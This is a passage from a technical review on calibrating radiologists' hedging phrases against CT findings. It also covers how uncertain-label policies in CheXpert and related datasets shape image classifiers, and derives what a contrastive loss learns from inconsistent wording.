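Here $w_{nm}$ is the part of report *n*'s curve that lies in group *m*, and $y_n$ is 1 if the CT report confirms the finding and 0 if it doesn't.

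Wang and colleagues used 100 groups, but five are enough for an example. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025), on a poster for *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, illustrate "likely" with α = 4 and β = 1. That curve has a mean of 0.8, and the part of it below any value *x* is simply $x^4$. The top group, from 0.8 to 1, therefore gets 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of every report that contains "likely". Suppose 100 reports say "likely edema" and CT confirms edema in 50 of the patients:

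| Stated probability | Reports' worth of weight | Average stated | Observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10.4 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 28.0 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 59.0 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The weighted average of the gaps is an ECE of 0.31. Had "likely" simply meant 80%, the ECE would have been 0.30.

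When a CT report also contains a hedging phrase, Wang and colleagues replace $y_n$ with the area under that phrase's curve above 0.5. For "likely", this is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94, which seems too high if "likely" in an X-ray report means 80% on average.

### A map from one phrase to another

A radiologist who learns that their ECE is 0.31 still doesn't know what to write. Wang and colleagues therefore compute a map that recommends replacements, using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another at the lowest cost. The quantity here is the use of phrases. The cost of replacing phrase *k* with phrase *l* is the change this makes to the ECE, divided by $a_k$, the share of all phrases that are *k*:

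$$C_{kl} = \frac{1}{a_k}\left(\mathrm{ECE}_{k\to l} - \mathrm{ECE}\right)$$

In the edema example, "maybe" (α = 2, β = 2) would fit the facts better than "likely". Its curve is symmetrical around 0.5, and replacing "likely" with "maybe" cuts the ECE from 0.31 to 0.17. The example has only one phrase, so $a_k$ is 1 and the cost is −0.14, where a negative cost means an improvement.

The program finds the set of replacements with the lowest total score, which includes a penalty for changing how often each phrase appears overall. It may recommend replacing only some uses of a phrase, such as 30% of the "likely"s with "maybe", though Wang and colleagues chose settings that mostly give one replacement per phrase. Without the penalty, optimizing only for calibration might turn every "present" into "maybe", which Wang and colleagues warn would make the reports much less useful to doctors.

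A map like this describes a radiologist's past reports on one finding. The researchers told MIT News they want to study whether radiologists can change their habits to follow it.

### Differences between findings and radiologists

Radiologists were generally underconfident about common findings such as atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and overconfident about more ambiguous ones such as infection. For edema, the map replaced "present" and "likely" with "may". Wang and colleagues built the maps on half of the report pairs and tested them on the other half, where they improved both the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score.

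For atelectasis, the paper contradicts itself. Its main text recommends replacing "absent" with "may", but the caption under the map has "may" replacing "present". Only the main text's version makes sense as a correction for underconfidence. Replacing "absent" with "may" raises the stated probability from 0 to about one half, whereas replacing "present" would lower it and make the underconfidence worse. Wang and colleagues also note that they could not lower the low end of the atelectasis curve without a radiologist who was better at recognizing when atelectasis is absent. This also fits the main text, because it implies that CT often showed atelectasis where the X-ray report had excluded it.

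It is less clear how many sentences the advice would change. Radiologists rarely write that atelectasis is absent. In the Lunguage++ reports, from another Boston hospital, only 11 of 674 mentions are definite negatives. If the program also counted reports that don't mention atelectasis as "absent", most of the "underconfidence" would come from small areas of collapse that the radiologist didn't see or didn't think worth mentioning.

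Wang and colleagues, who gave the radiologists pseudonyms, found that they favoured different phrases. "Bo" often wrote "may", while "Christen" often wrote "likely". "Avinash" had a calibration curve much like Bo's but was less well calibrated overall, presumably because Avinash used the worst-calibrated phrases more often.

"Likely edema" and "likely atelectasis" seem to be correct at different rates, and the rates also depend on who dictated the report. For a model trained on such reports, this is a worse problem than a uniform bias. If every radiologist overstated "likely" by ten points, a single correction could fix it. A conversion that gives a phrase the same probability for every finding, like the S-shaped curve behind Lunguage++, cannot be right for all of them.

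### How the method flattens the curve

The general pattern, with too little confidence at the low end and too much at the high end, needs more caution. Imagine a radiologist who writes "maybe" in 100 reports and "likely" in another 100, and suppose CT confirms 50 of the first hundred findings and 80 of the second. Both rates match the averages of the curves used above, so anyone would call this radiologist well calibrated. The new ECE gives a different answer:

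| Stated probability | Average stated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The ECE is 0.13, and the radiologist looks underconfident at the low end and overconfident at the high end. This happens because the method assigns about a tenth of every "maybe" to the lowest group, as if the radiologist had meant less than 20%. Nobody knows which patients the radiologist was least sure about, so the method takes the same tenth from each report, and half of the findings in that tenth turn out to be present, as in the rest. Wider curves strengthen the effect and narrower ones weaken it, even when the radiologist's wording stays the same.

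Wang and colleagues connect the pattern to earlier research on how people misjudge probabilities, and some of it may well be real. Counting how many "likely" findings CT confirmed would help to separate real misjudgment from an effect of the method, but they report their results as curves. The differences between findings are more likely to be real, since a method that flattens every curve could not easily make radiologists look underconfident about atelectasis and overconfident about infection.

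The way patients were selected may also narrow the measured gap between "possible" and "likely". The 2,662 pairs came from the records of about 70,000 patients, and most people who have a chest X-ray don't have a CT scan within 12 hours. MIT News gives the example of a doctor who orders a CT to confirm a "possible" pneumonia but may prescribe antibiotics at once for a "likely" one. If doctors order CTs for the "possible" cases that worry them most, CT will confirm a larger share of them than it would of all "possible" cases. The "likely" cases that still get a CT may include those in which the doctor doubted the radiologist, and CT will confirm fewer of those. The size of these effects is unknown, but collecting more pairs of the same kind would not remove them.

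Labeling errors could also make high-probability phrases look overconfident and low-probability phrases look underconfident. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, extracted each finding and its phrase from all the reports. On about 150 reports that the team had labeled by hand, it was right 97% of the time for X-ray reports and 91% for CT reports. The team had used those same reports to improve the extraction, so accuracy on the rest is probably lower. If the 9% of CT errors flipped answers at random, a phrase that was right 80% of the time would appear to be right about 75% of the time, and one that was right 10% of the time would appear to be right about 17% of the time.

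CT is also a better reference for some findings than for others. It shows collapsed lung well. In suspected pneumonia, it shows the hazy patch more clearly than an X-ray does, but not whether an infection caused it, so a careful radiologist may well write "may represent pneumonia" in the CT report after an X-ray report of "likely pneumonia". Wang and colleagues' rule would count that as about half a confirmation, which could explain some of the apparent overconfidence about infection. Edema can clear within hours of treatment, so a correct X-ray report could look wrong by the time of the CT.

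All of this also assumes that radiologists use hedging phrases to express how likely they think a finding is, but they may instead be hedging defensively. *The rules of actionable reporting*, guidance for radiologists from October 2026, defines hedging as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". If hedges are defensive, CT can still show how often the finding was present, which is what matters for training a model, but the gap between that frequency and the survey curve would reflect caution as much as poor judgment.

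### The same method on language models from 2024

For language models, Wang and colleagues also computed the ordinary ECE from the average of each phrase, which avoids the flattening. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on science exam questions (SciQ) and questions designed to elicit common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The models answered each question and added either a probability or one of twelve phrases, from "impossible" to "definitely".

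Phrases gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than numerical probabilities. On the science questions, the ECE was 0.06 to 0.17 with phrases and 0.18 to 0.24 with probabilities. On the misconceptions, it was 0.22 to 0.28 with phrases and 0.42 to 0.52 with probabilities. The map cut the error on the misconceptions to between 0.04 and 0.10, but made almost no difference to GPT-4o and Claude on the science questions, where they were already well calibrated. An older correction that works on numbers did about as well, but the map has the advantage of returning a phrase.

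GPT-4o had supplied the twelve phrases and their distributions. When Wang and colleagues instead used phrases with distributions from a survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates, all three models were worse calibrated. All of these models are now several generations old, but the result illustrates how a model can use "probably" consistently and still attach different probabilities to it than its readers do.

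### Checks against surgery and biopsy

Other doctors have checked hedging phrases against firmer evidence than a second report. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* compared CT reports with what surgeons and pathologists found or, for patients who had no operation, with the diagnosis at discharge. Radiologists' wording, sorted into three broad groups, was a good guide to who had appendicitis. Among 983 patients at a Bangkok hospital, 0.8% of those with a negative report had it, compared with 35.5% of those with an indeterminate report and 95.2% of those with a positive one.

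The two reviewers reread the wording and moved 33 reports from indeterminate to negative, which cut the indeterminate share from 15.5% to 12.0%. Only one of those 33 patients had appendicitis, compared with 53 of the 119 whose reports stayed indeterminate. So by reading the rest of the report, the reviewers could tell which hedges expressed real doubt. In one case, the radiologist wrote that appendicitis "cannot be excluded" about an appendix of borderline size, and the reviewers correctly took this to mean a normal appendix.

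With one case in 33, the true rate could be as high as about 16%, so these hedges were not necessarily harmless. The reviewers also reread only the indeterminate reports, so rereading could lower the number of indeterminate reports but not raise it. The border between the groups is partly arbitrary, because "probable" counted as indeterminate and "likely" as positive, although many radiologists use the two words interchangeably.

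The finding still matters for image–text training, because the clues that showed a hedge was empty were often outside the hedged sentence. A model like ConVIRT, which trains on one random sentence at a time, would not have them. Some clues are stock phrases, such as a request for "clinical correlation", which appeared in 33% of the reports that stayed indeterminate, 6% of the negative ones and 1% of the positive ones. This phrase gives little information about the appendix, but a model could learn it as a sign of doubt.

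The evidence on single phrases is more limited, and the most direct comes from animals. *Likelihood of Neoplasia for Diagnoses Modified by Probability Terms* (Christopher and Ku, 2018) checked 367 diagnoses that veterinary pathologists had made from lymph node cells of dogs and cats against tissue samples from the same nodes. After three cases were excluded because the tissue sample had probably missed the tumor, all 94 unhedged diagnoses of cancer were right. Of the 66 hedged ones, 48 (73%) were right. These samples are large enough to show that hedged diagnoses of cancer were less likely to be right.

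The samples are too small to rank the phrases. "Possible" was right more often than "probable" (13 of 15 cases versus 33 of 43), the reverse of what the words suggest, but the difference could easily be chance. "Cannot rule out" was right in 2 of 7 cases and was the only one of ten terms that differed significantly from the rest. With so few cases, though, its 95% interval runs from 4% to 71%, which includes nearly every probability that doctors gave the phrase in surveys.

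In all seven cases, the pathologist had diagnosed something benign and added that lymphoma could not be ruled out. Of the 179 nodes that pathologists called benign without any hedge, 61 (34%) contained cancer. In this small sample, nodes with the warning did not contain cancer more often than nodes without it. Seven animals are too few to show that "cannot rule out" is uninformative, least of all for pneumonia on a chest X-ray, but a hospital with paired X-ray and CT reports could run the same comparison on hundreds of patients.

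## The uncertain label in CheXpert and what models made of it

Few hospitals have paired CT reports for their X-rays, so a team that trains an image classifier on reports has to decide how to label hedged mentions. When Irvin and colleagues released CheXpert in 2019, they compared five ways of doing this on the same data. Their comparison is still the clearest experiment on how the interpretation of hedges changes a trained image model. The dataset contains 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. The models are classifiers, not contrastive models. They take an X-ray and output a probability for each of fourteen observations, and the reports are used in training only as a source of labels.

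### How the labeler detects a hedge

The CheXpert labeler works on the Impression section. It parses each sentence and checks every mention of a finding against some uncertainty rules, then negation rules, then the remaining uncertainty rules. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. The order matters for "cannot exclude pneumothorax". One negation rule matches "exclude" followed by a finding, and would mark the pneumothorax as absent if a "cannot exclude" rule did not match the phrase first.

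If a report mentions a finding several times, one positive mention outweighs any hedges, and one hedge outweighs any denials. The strength of the hedge makes no difference, so "most likely" and "cannot exclude" both become "uncertain". The label also covers sentences without a hedging phrase, such as "heart size is stable", which leaves open whether the heart was enlarged to begin with.

Irvin and colleagues tested the labeler on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labeled. An F1 score of 1 would mean it found every true case and flagged nothing else. For detecting uncertainty, its F1 was 0.94 for atelectasis, 0.82 for pneumonia, 0.71 for pleural effusion and only 0.29 for lung opacity.

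The training set contains these labels, counted by study:

| Finding | Positive | Uncertain | Uncertain share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 4,576 | 15,658 | 77% |
| Consolidation | 12,730 | 23,976 | 65% |
| Atelectasis | 29,333 | 29,377 | 50% |
| Cardiomegaly | 23,002 | 6,597 | 22% |
| Edema | 48,905 | 11,571 | 19% |
| Pneumothorax | 17,313 | 2,663 | 13% |
| Pleural effusion | 75,696 | 9,419 | 11% |
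| Fracture | 7,270 | 484 | 6% |

Pneumonia has the highest rate of uncertainty in CheXpert, as it did in the Boston reports that Rabaey and colleagues converted into probabilities. Cardiomegaly is the exception, at 22% in CheXpert compared with 2% in Boston. Much of the difference probably comes from sentences that call the heart "stable", which the labeler counts as uncertain.

### Five policies for one label

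Irvin and colleagues called their approaches U-Ignore, U-Zeros, U-Ones, U-SelfTrained and U-MultiClass. In all but the last, the classifier learns by lowering the cross-entropy loss for each finding:

$$\ell = -\left[\,t\log p + (1-t)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Here *p* is the model's probability and *t* is the target, 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. If the model can't tell a group of X-rays apart, the loss is lowest when *p* equals their average target. This lets us work out what each policy would do in an ideal case.

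Suppose that in 100 X-rays with a hazy patch, 20 are labeled positive for some finding, 40 uncertain and 40 negative. In another 100 with a sharper shadow, 30 are labeled positive, 70 negative and none uncertain.

| Policy | Treatment of an uncertain label | Output, hazy patch | Output, sharp shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Ignore | Leave this finding out of the loss for this X-ray | 0.33 | 0.30 |
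| U-Zeros | Treat as negative (*t* = 0) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| U-Ones | Treat as positive (*t* = 1) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| U-SelfTrained | Train with U-Ignore, then use that model's prediction as *t* and train again | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| U-MultiClass | Predict "uncertain" as a third class, then compare only positive with negative | 0.33 | 0.30 |

If 40% of the hedged cases have the disease and the definite labels are right, then 36 of the 100 patients with a hazy patch are ill. That is more than in the other group, and only U-Zeros ranks the two groups incorrectly. If 10% of the hedged cases have it, 24 of the 100 are ill, fewer than in the other group, and only U-Zeros ranks them correctly. So the best policy for ranking depends on how often hedges about that finding turn out to be true. None of the policies gives the right probability in either case.

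In practice the three policies that tie here can differ, because leaving out labels shrinks the training set and a third class may teach the network to notice borderline cases. Irvin and colleagues trained the same network three times under each policy and averaged the predictions of 30 saved versions. They tested the result on 200 studies that three radiologists had labeled by looking at the images. These are the AUCs:

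| Policy | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Ignore | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| U-Zeros | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| U-Ones | **0.858** | 0.832 | 0.899 | **0.941** | 0.934 |
| U-SelfTrained | 0.833 | 0.831 | **0.939** | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| U-MultiClass | 0.821 | **0.854** | 0.937 | 0.928 | **0.936** |

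With 200 studies, the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for the best atelectasis score runs from 0.806 to 0.910. The gap between the best and worst policy was statistically significant only for atelectasis and cardiomegaly. Pneumonia, the finding with the largest share of uncertain labels, was not among the five findings evaluated.

### Why the best policy differs

Irvin and colleagues suggest that radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" mostly mean that atelectasis is the most likely explanation, so treating the hedge as positive is usually right. They suspect the same of "possible mild pulmonary edema".

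Consolidation is more interesting, because its hedges often come from the same sentence. Radiologists at Stanford very commonly wrote "findings may represent atelectasis versus consolidation", and the labeler marks both as uncertain. The radiologists who labeled the images often decided that such cases were atelectasis and not consolidation. One hedging phrase, in one sentence, was therefore mostly true of one finding and mostly false of the other. (The paper's text names U-Zeros as the best policy for consolidation, but its own table has self-training slightly ahead.)

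For cardiomegaly, the uncertain label covers both borderline hearts ("minimal cardiac enlargement") and hearts described only as unchanged. Neither 0 nor 1 suits all of these cases, and U-Ignore discards the borderline ones that a model could use to learn where the boundary lies.

Irvin and colleagues thought of these explanations after seeing the results, so it matters whether the pattern recurs. It recurred for atelectasis when Pham, Le and colleagues (2019) trained their own network on CheXpert in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies*. Their AUC was 0.745 with hedges treated as negative and 0.800 with hedges treated as positive. For consolidation, both readings gave 0.882, while ignoring the hedges gave 0.915. This fits the idea that U-Ones hurts for consolidation, but not the idea that U-Zeros helps. Pham and colleagues used the same 200 test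 studies, so their results test the pattern in a newly trained network but not at another hospital.

The policy hardly matters when hedges are rare, because it changes too few labels to make much difference to the model. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development*, Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) compared treating hedges as positive with treating them as negative on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb, and found no significant difference in AUC. For the elbow, only 492 of about 87,000 labels used to develop the models were uncertain. GPT-4o, which extracted the labels, also missed many hedges. In the elbow test set, a human checker found uncertain labels in 78 reports, while GPT-4o found them in 48.

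The CheXpert policies are still in use. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tests whether classifiers' confidence is reliable on X-rays from another dataset. It trains with U-Ones for every finding, but when testing each finding it drops the cases labeled uncertain, which removes 133 of 1,835 for pleural effusion. This makes scoring easier, but it leaves a study of confidence without the cases in which a radiologist had doubts. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends keeping uncertain findings explicit and documenting how each dataset handles them.

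Irvin and colleagues measured calibration only for their final model, which combined the best policy for each finding. Their experiment therefore shows how the policies affect ranking, but not which one gives the most accurate probabilities.

### Labels from reports and labels from images

A policy applies one rule to every hedge about a finding. In principle, a program could do better by using the rest of the report, but it would need something other than the report to learn from.

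In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) first measured how much could be gained by resolving uncertain labels correctly. For the 500 studies in the CheXpert test set, five radiologists had labeled the images without the reports, and another radiologist had labeled the Impressions without the images. Jain and colleagues scored the report labels against the image labels twice, once with every uncertain label resolved correctly and once with every one resolved wrongly. F1 ranged from 0.23 to 0.60 for atelectasis, but only from 0.42 to 0.46 for cardiomegaly.

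Hedging thus explains much of the problem for atelectasis but little of it for an enlarged heart. Even with every hedge resolved correctly, the F1 is 0.60, which is poor. In 101 of the 500 studies, the image readers saw an enlarged heart but the report label was negative, often because radiologists in intensive care stop mentioning an enlarged heart that hasn't changed. In other cases, the radiologist who wrote the report used information that the image readers lacked. For example, "decreased pulmonary edema" describes a change from an earlier X-ray, and someone who sees only the later one may call it clear.

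VisualCheXbert is a labeler trained to predict what the image shows. Jain and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. They trained an image classifier on CheXpert and ran it on the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, which gave each X-ray a probability for every observation.
2. They trained BERT, a text network, to predict those probabilities from the Impressions alone.
3. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, that turns BERT's fourteen outputs into a yes or no for each finding.

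Nobody has to specify what "possible" means, because BERT learns how to value it from the image classifier's output. If "possible atelectasis" tends to accompany X-rays on which the classifier detects atelectasis, BERT learns to give the phrase a high value. It can give "possible" a lower value in front of another finding.

Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, compared this labeler with the original one under both readings of a hedge. They also trained image classifiers on each set of labels:

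| Finding | F1 of labels: hedges negative | Hedges positive | VisualCheXbert | AUC of image model: hedges negative | Hedges positive | VisualCheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Edema | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
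| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

Reading hedges as positive instead of negative raises F1 for atelectasis from 0.30 to 0.51, and learning from images raises it to 0.63. Neither approach changes F1 for pleural effusion.

A fixed reading of the uncertain label failed badly in the last row, for widening of the heart and the middle of the chest. The AUC of 0.30 means that the model usually ranked patients without the finding above patients with it. A likely reason is that reports of an enlarged heart often leave this broader category blank, which training treats as negative, while a remark about an "unchanged" outline counts as uncertain and here becomes positive. The positive labels would then have gone largely to ordinary hearts. Better labels mostly go with better image models in this table, but for this finding U-Ones doubled the F1 of the labels and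 still produced a classifier that was worse than chance.

BERT accounts for less of the improvement than it appears to in the table. In the VisualCheXbert paper, Jain and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression directly to the old labeler's output, using all fourteen labels to predict each finding. For atelectasis, the regression also reached 0.63. Across eight conditions, the average F1 was 0.54 for the better of the two fixed readings, 0.65 for the regression and 0.68 for VisualCheXbert. Most of the improvement came from using labels read from the images to set the weight of each kind of report label. These image labels came from the 500 test studies. Jain and colleagues left out each study in turn when scoring the labels, but they also tested the classifiers trained on VisualCheXbert's labels on those 500 studies, so the classifiers' AUCs may be slightly too high.

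### Targets between 0 and 1

Pham and colleagues applied label smoothing only to the uncertain labels. This method replaces hard targets of 0 or 1 with softer ones so that a model becomes less confident about labels that may be wrong. In one version they replaced each uncertain label with a random number between 0.55 and 0.85, and in another with one between 0 and 0.3.

| Treatment of hedges | Atelectasis | Consolidation | Mean AUC, five findings |
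|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.768 | 0.915 | 0.863 |
| Target 1 | 0.800 | 0.882 | 0.860 |
| Random, 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.818 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| Target 0 | 0.745 | 0.882 | 0.858 |
| Random, 0 to 0.3 | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.871 |

Both versions helped by about the same amount on average, although one treats a hedged finding as probably present and the other as probably absent. The average gain may therefore come from softening labels that are often wrong, since it can't come from finding the right probability for a hedge. The findings again differed, with atelectasis doing better under high targets and consolidation under low ones. The randomness probably matters little, because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the target, so a random number between 0.55 and 0.85 has the same average effect as a constant 0.70. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the ranges heuristically. Their best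 single network, with a mean AUC of 0.894, also used a training method that exploits the hierarchy of findings.

All hedges still get the same treatment in that scheme. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning*, graded them. Each mention gets a score *u* from −3 (definitely absent) through 0 (completely ambiguous) to 3 (definitely present). The score determines a smoothing rate *r*, which determines the target *t*:

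$$r = 1 - 0.417\,|u|, \qquad t = (1-r)\,y + \frac{r}{2}$$

Here *y* is 1 if the score is zero or above and 0 if it is negative. Suppose "probable pneumonia" gets a score of 1, for moderate confidence. Then *r* is 0.583, and the target is 0.417 + 0.2915, or about 0.71. Scores of −1, 0 and 2 would give targets of 0.29, 0.5 and 0.92. The two formulas combine into a straight line, *t* = 0.5 + 0.2085*u*.

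The line also gives targets above 1 and below 0. An unhedged "pneumonia" has a score of 3 and a target of 1.125, and "no pneumonia" has a target of −0.125. Zhang and colleagues intended this as extra reinforcement for confident statements, but no probability can reach 1.125, so the loss always pushes the output higher. Consider a group of similar X-rays with only definite labels, of which a share *s* is positive. Their average target is 1.25*s* − 0.125. If 80% are positive, the model learns to output 87.5%, and at 90% or more the loss pushes it toward complete certainty. The scheme was meant to reflect radiologists' doubts, but it also trains the model to be overconfident about findings they reported without hedging.

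Zhang and colleagues say they want well-calibrated predictions but report only AUC, which would not reveal this problem. On AUC, their model beat nine others on 13 of 14 findings and was a close second on nodules. For pneumonia, its AUC was 0.779, compared with 0.758 for the next best model. The other models had different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graded targets, though in an ablation (retraining with parts of the method removed), the new loss accounted for the largest share of the improvement.

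The test labels are a bigger problem. They come from CAD-Chest, which extracts labels from MIMIC-CXR reports, rather than from radiologists rereading the images. A higher AUC therefore means that the model better predicts what radiologists wrote in the reports. Some categories also include strange items, such as a winding aorta under "mass" and low blood oxygen, which an X-ray can't show, under "edema".

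CAD-Chest may also miss hedges. *Expert Uncertainty and Severity Aware Chest X-Ray Classification by Multi-Relationship Graph Learning* (2023), which introduced labels of this kind, sorted mentions into probabilities of 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. For pneumonia it counted 4,356 at 1.0 and 3,871 at the lower levels, so 47% were hedged. In Rabaey and colleagues' hand-annotated reports from the same hospital, the share was 87%. The 2023 count covers only X-rays taken from back to front, usually of patients well enough to stand, which may explain some of the gap. If the rest comes from missed hedges, Zhang and colleagues trained on many doubtful cases of pneumonia with a target of 1.125.

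### A text classifier's own uncertainty

*Hesitation is defeat?* (Manzo and Ive, 2025) tested whether a model trained on yes-or-no labels for edema would make less certain predictions when a report was hedged. They trained BERT to predict the CheXpert label from MIMIC-CXR reports, 20% of which had an uncertain label. In separate runs, they changed the uncertain labels to all positive, all negative, or a random split of half positive and half negative.

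Manzo and Ive measured the model's uncertainty by making ten predictions per report, each with random parts of the network switched off. They calculated the entropy of the average prediction, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, and the spread of the ten predictions, which shows how much they disagree. They then correlated both measures with two signs of doubt, namely whether the CheXpert labeler called the report uncertain and whether that labeler disagreed with an older one, NegBio.

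| Hedges in training | Entropy and "uncertain" label | Entropy and labeler disagreement | Spread and "uncertain" label | Spread and labeler disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half positive | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| All positive | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| All negative | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Although Manzo and Ive describe the overall correlation as modest, the coefficients vary too much between rows for one word to describe them all. A correlation of 0.85 is strong, but the training procedure nearly guarantees it. If "possible edema" gets a coin-flip label, the model's best prediction is 50%, where entropy peaks. Its accuracy of about 88% fits this account, since a perfect reader would correctly label the 80% of reports that are unhedged and half of the rest, or 90% overall.

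When every hedge counted as positive, accuracy rose to about 98% and the correlation vanished. The model could easily recognize hedged reports, but it had learned to classify "possible edema" as positive with high confidence. The weaker correlations with labeler disagreement are also partly an artifact of the random labels, which raised disagreement between the two labelers from 3.6% to 10.8% of reports. Most of the disagreement the model had to predict was therefore random.

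So a classifier's confidence about a hedged report depends on the labels that hedged reports had in training, not on the hedged wording itself. The experiment involves no images, but training an image classifier with U-Ones likewise rewards confident predictions on any X-ray that looks like those with hedged reports.

### From labels to the text itself

A contrastive model trains on the report as written, so there is no uncertain label that needs a policy. The text keeps the distinction between "possible atelectasis" and "atelectasis", which U-Ones removes.

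*GreenRFM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of label policies in such a model, using CT scans. It first trains an image encoder and a text encoder on labels extracted from reports, then aligns the encoders with a contrastive loss while continuing to train on the labels. On abdominal scans, it compares five treatments of uncertain labels, including leaving them out, giving them a target of 0.5 and treating them as a separate class. After alignment, zero-shot AUC was between 0.831 and 0.850, and ECE was between 0.24 and 0.28, up from 0.16 to 0.17 before alignment. Calibration was therefore worse after alignment under every policy, and the change was larger than the differences between policies.

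These figures are weaker evidence about hedges than they appear, because the same label also covers findings that a report never mentions. In one of Li and colleagues' chest CT collections, 92% of the hiatal hernia labels are "uncertain or missing", and many of those surely come from reports that don't mention a hernia.

In a stress test in the same paper, Li and colleagues inverted every definite label, so that "present" became "absent" and vice versa. After the first stage, the image encoder ranked patients mostly backwards, with an AUC of 0.135. After alignment with the reports, its zero-shot AUC was 0.826, compared with 0.835 for a model trained on correct labels. The encoder had apparently learned the right visual features under the wrong names, and the reports supplied the right names. Even with 60% of the labels flipped, which leaves little usable signal, zero-shot AUC was 0.767. The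 text a model trains on therefore largely determines what it calls a finding, and a careful label policy can't be relied on to correct what the model learns from hedged sentences.

The CheXpert results that carry over best to contrastive models are those about the reports and images. "Atelectasis versus consolidation" accompanies X-rays that mostly show atelectasis, regardless of which kind of model is trained on them. Training a contrastive model to match this sentence to such images encourages it to place them near both words, and no one can switch consolidation to U-Zeros. The AUC differences between policies don't carry over, because contrastive training doesn't involve choosing a policy. VisualCheXbert is somewhat encouraging, since its text network learned from images how likely a hedged finding is to be present. But its targets were probabilities for each finding, whereas a contrastive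 model learns only which report belongs to which image.

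## What the contrastive loss learns from an inconsistent phrase: a worked example

With unlimited data and encoders flexible enough to fit anything, a contrastive model would learn how much more often each image and text occur together than they would by chance. We can therefore calculate what such a model would learn from a phrase that two radiologists use differently, which is a compromise that is wrong for both of them. The numbers in the examples are invented, and real models fall short of this ideal, but the calculation shows which problems more data would solve and which it wouldn't.

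### The optimum of the loss

Take one text *t* and a batch of *N* images, one of which is its true partner. The partner comes from p(x|t), the distribution of images that accompany this text. The other images come from p(x), the distribution of all images. If image *i* is the partner, the probability of the whole batch is p(xᵢ|t) times p(xₖ) for every other image. Dividing by the product of all the p(xₖ), which is the same for every candidate, leaves a simple ratio. So someone who knew both distributions would give image *i* this probability of being the partner:

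$$P(i \mid t) = \frac{p(x_i \mid t)/p(x_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} p(x_k \mid t)/p(x_k)}$$

The model's output is a softmax over its scores *g*, each the cosine similarity divided by the temperature. The average loss is lowest when the softmax gives exactly these probabilities, which requires exp(*g*) to be proportional to p(x|t)/p(x). van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, derived this result and noted that it holds for any number of wrong candidates.

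"Proportional" leaves some freedom. Adding the same amount to a text's score with every image changes nothing, because the softmax cancels it. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, therefore write the optimum as log p(t|x) + c(t), where c(t) can be any function of the text. But CLIP also runs the softmax in the other direction, choosing among texts for each image, and there c(t) does matter. With both directions, the only freedom left is one constant shared by all pairs, as Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, state:

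$$g^*(x,t) = \log \frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)} + \text{constant}$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the text. It is 0 if the two are unrelated, positive if they occur together more often than chance, and negative if they occur together less often. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Stuart and Wolf, 2026) derives the same quantity by treating CLIP as an estimate of the joint distribution of images and texts. Because of the constant, only differences between scores are meaningful. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) adds an anchor to the one-directional loss to allow a consistent estimate of the ratio itself, but this didn't improve the learned representations.

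The model learns how to score "cannot exclude pneumonia" against an image from the images that radiologists used the phrase to describe. The phrase's dictionary meaning is not part of the formula. If radiologists used the phrase only for healthy lungs, the model would learn to match it with healthy lungs.

### Two writers, one phrase

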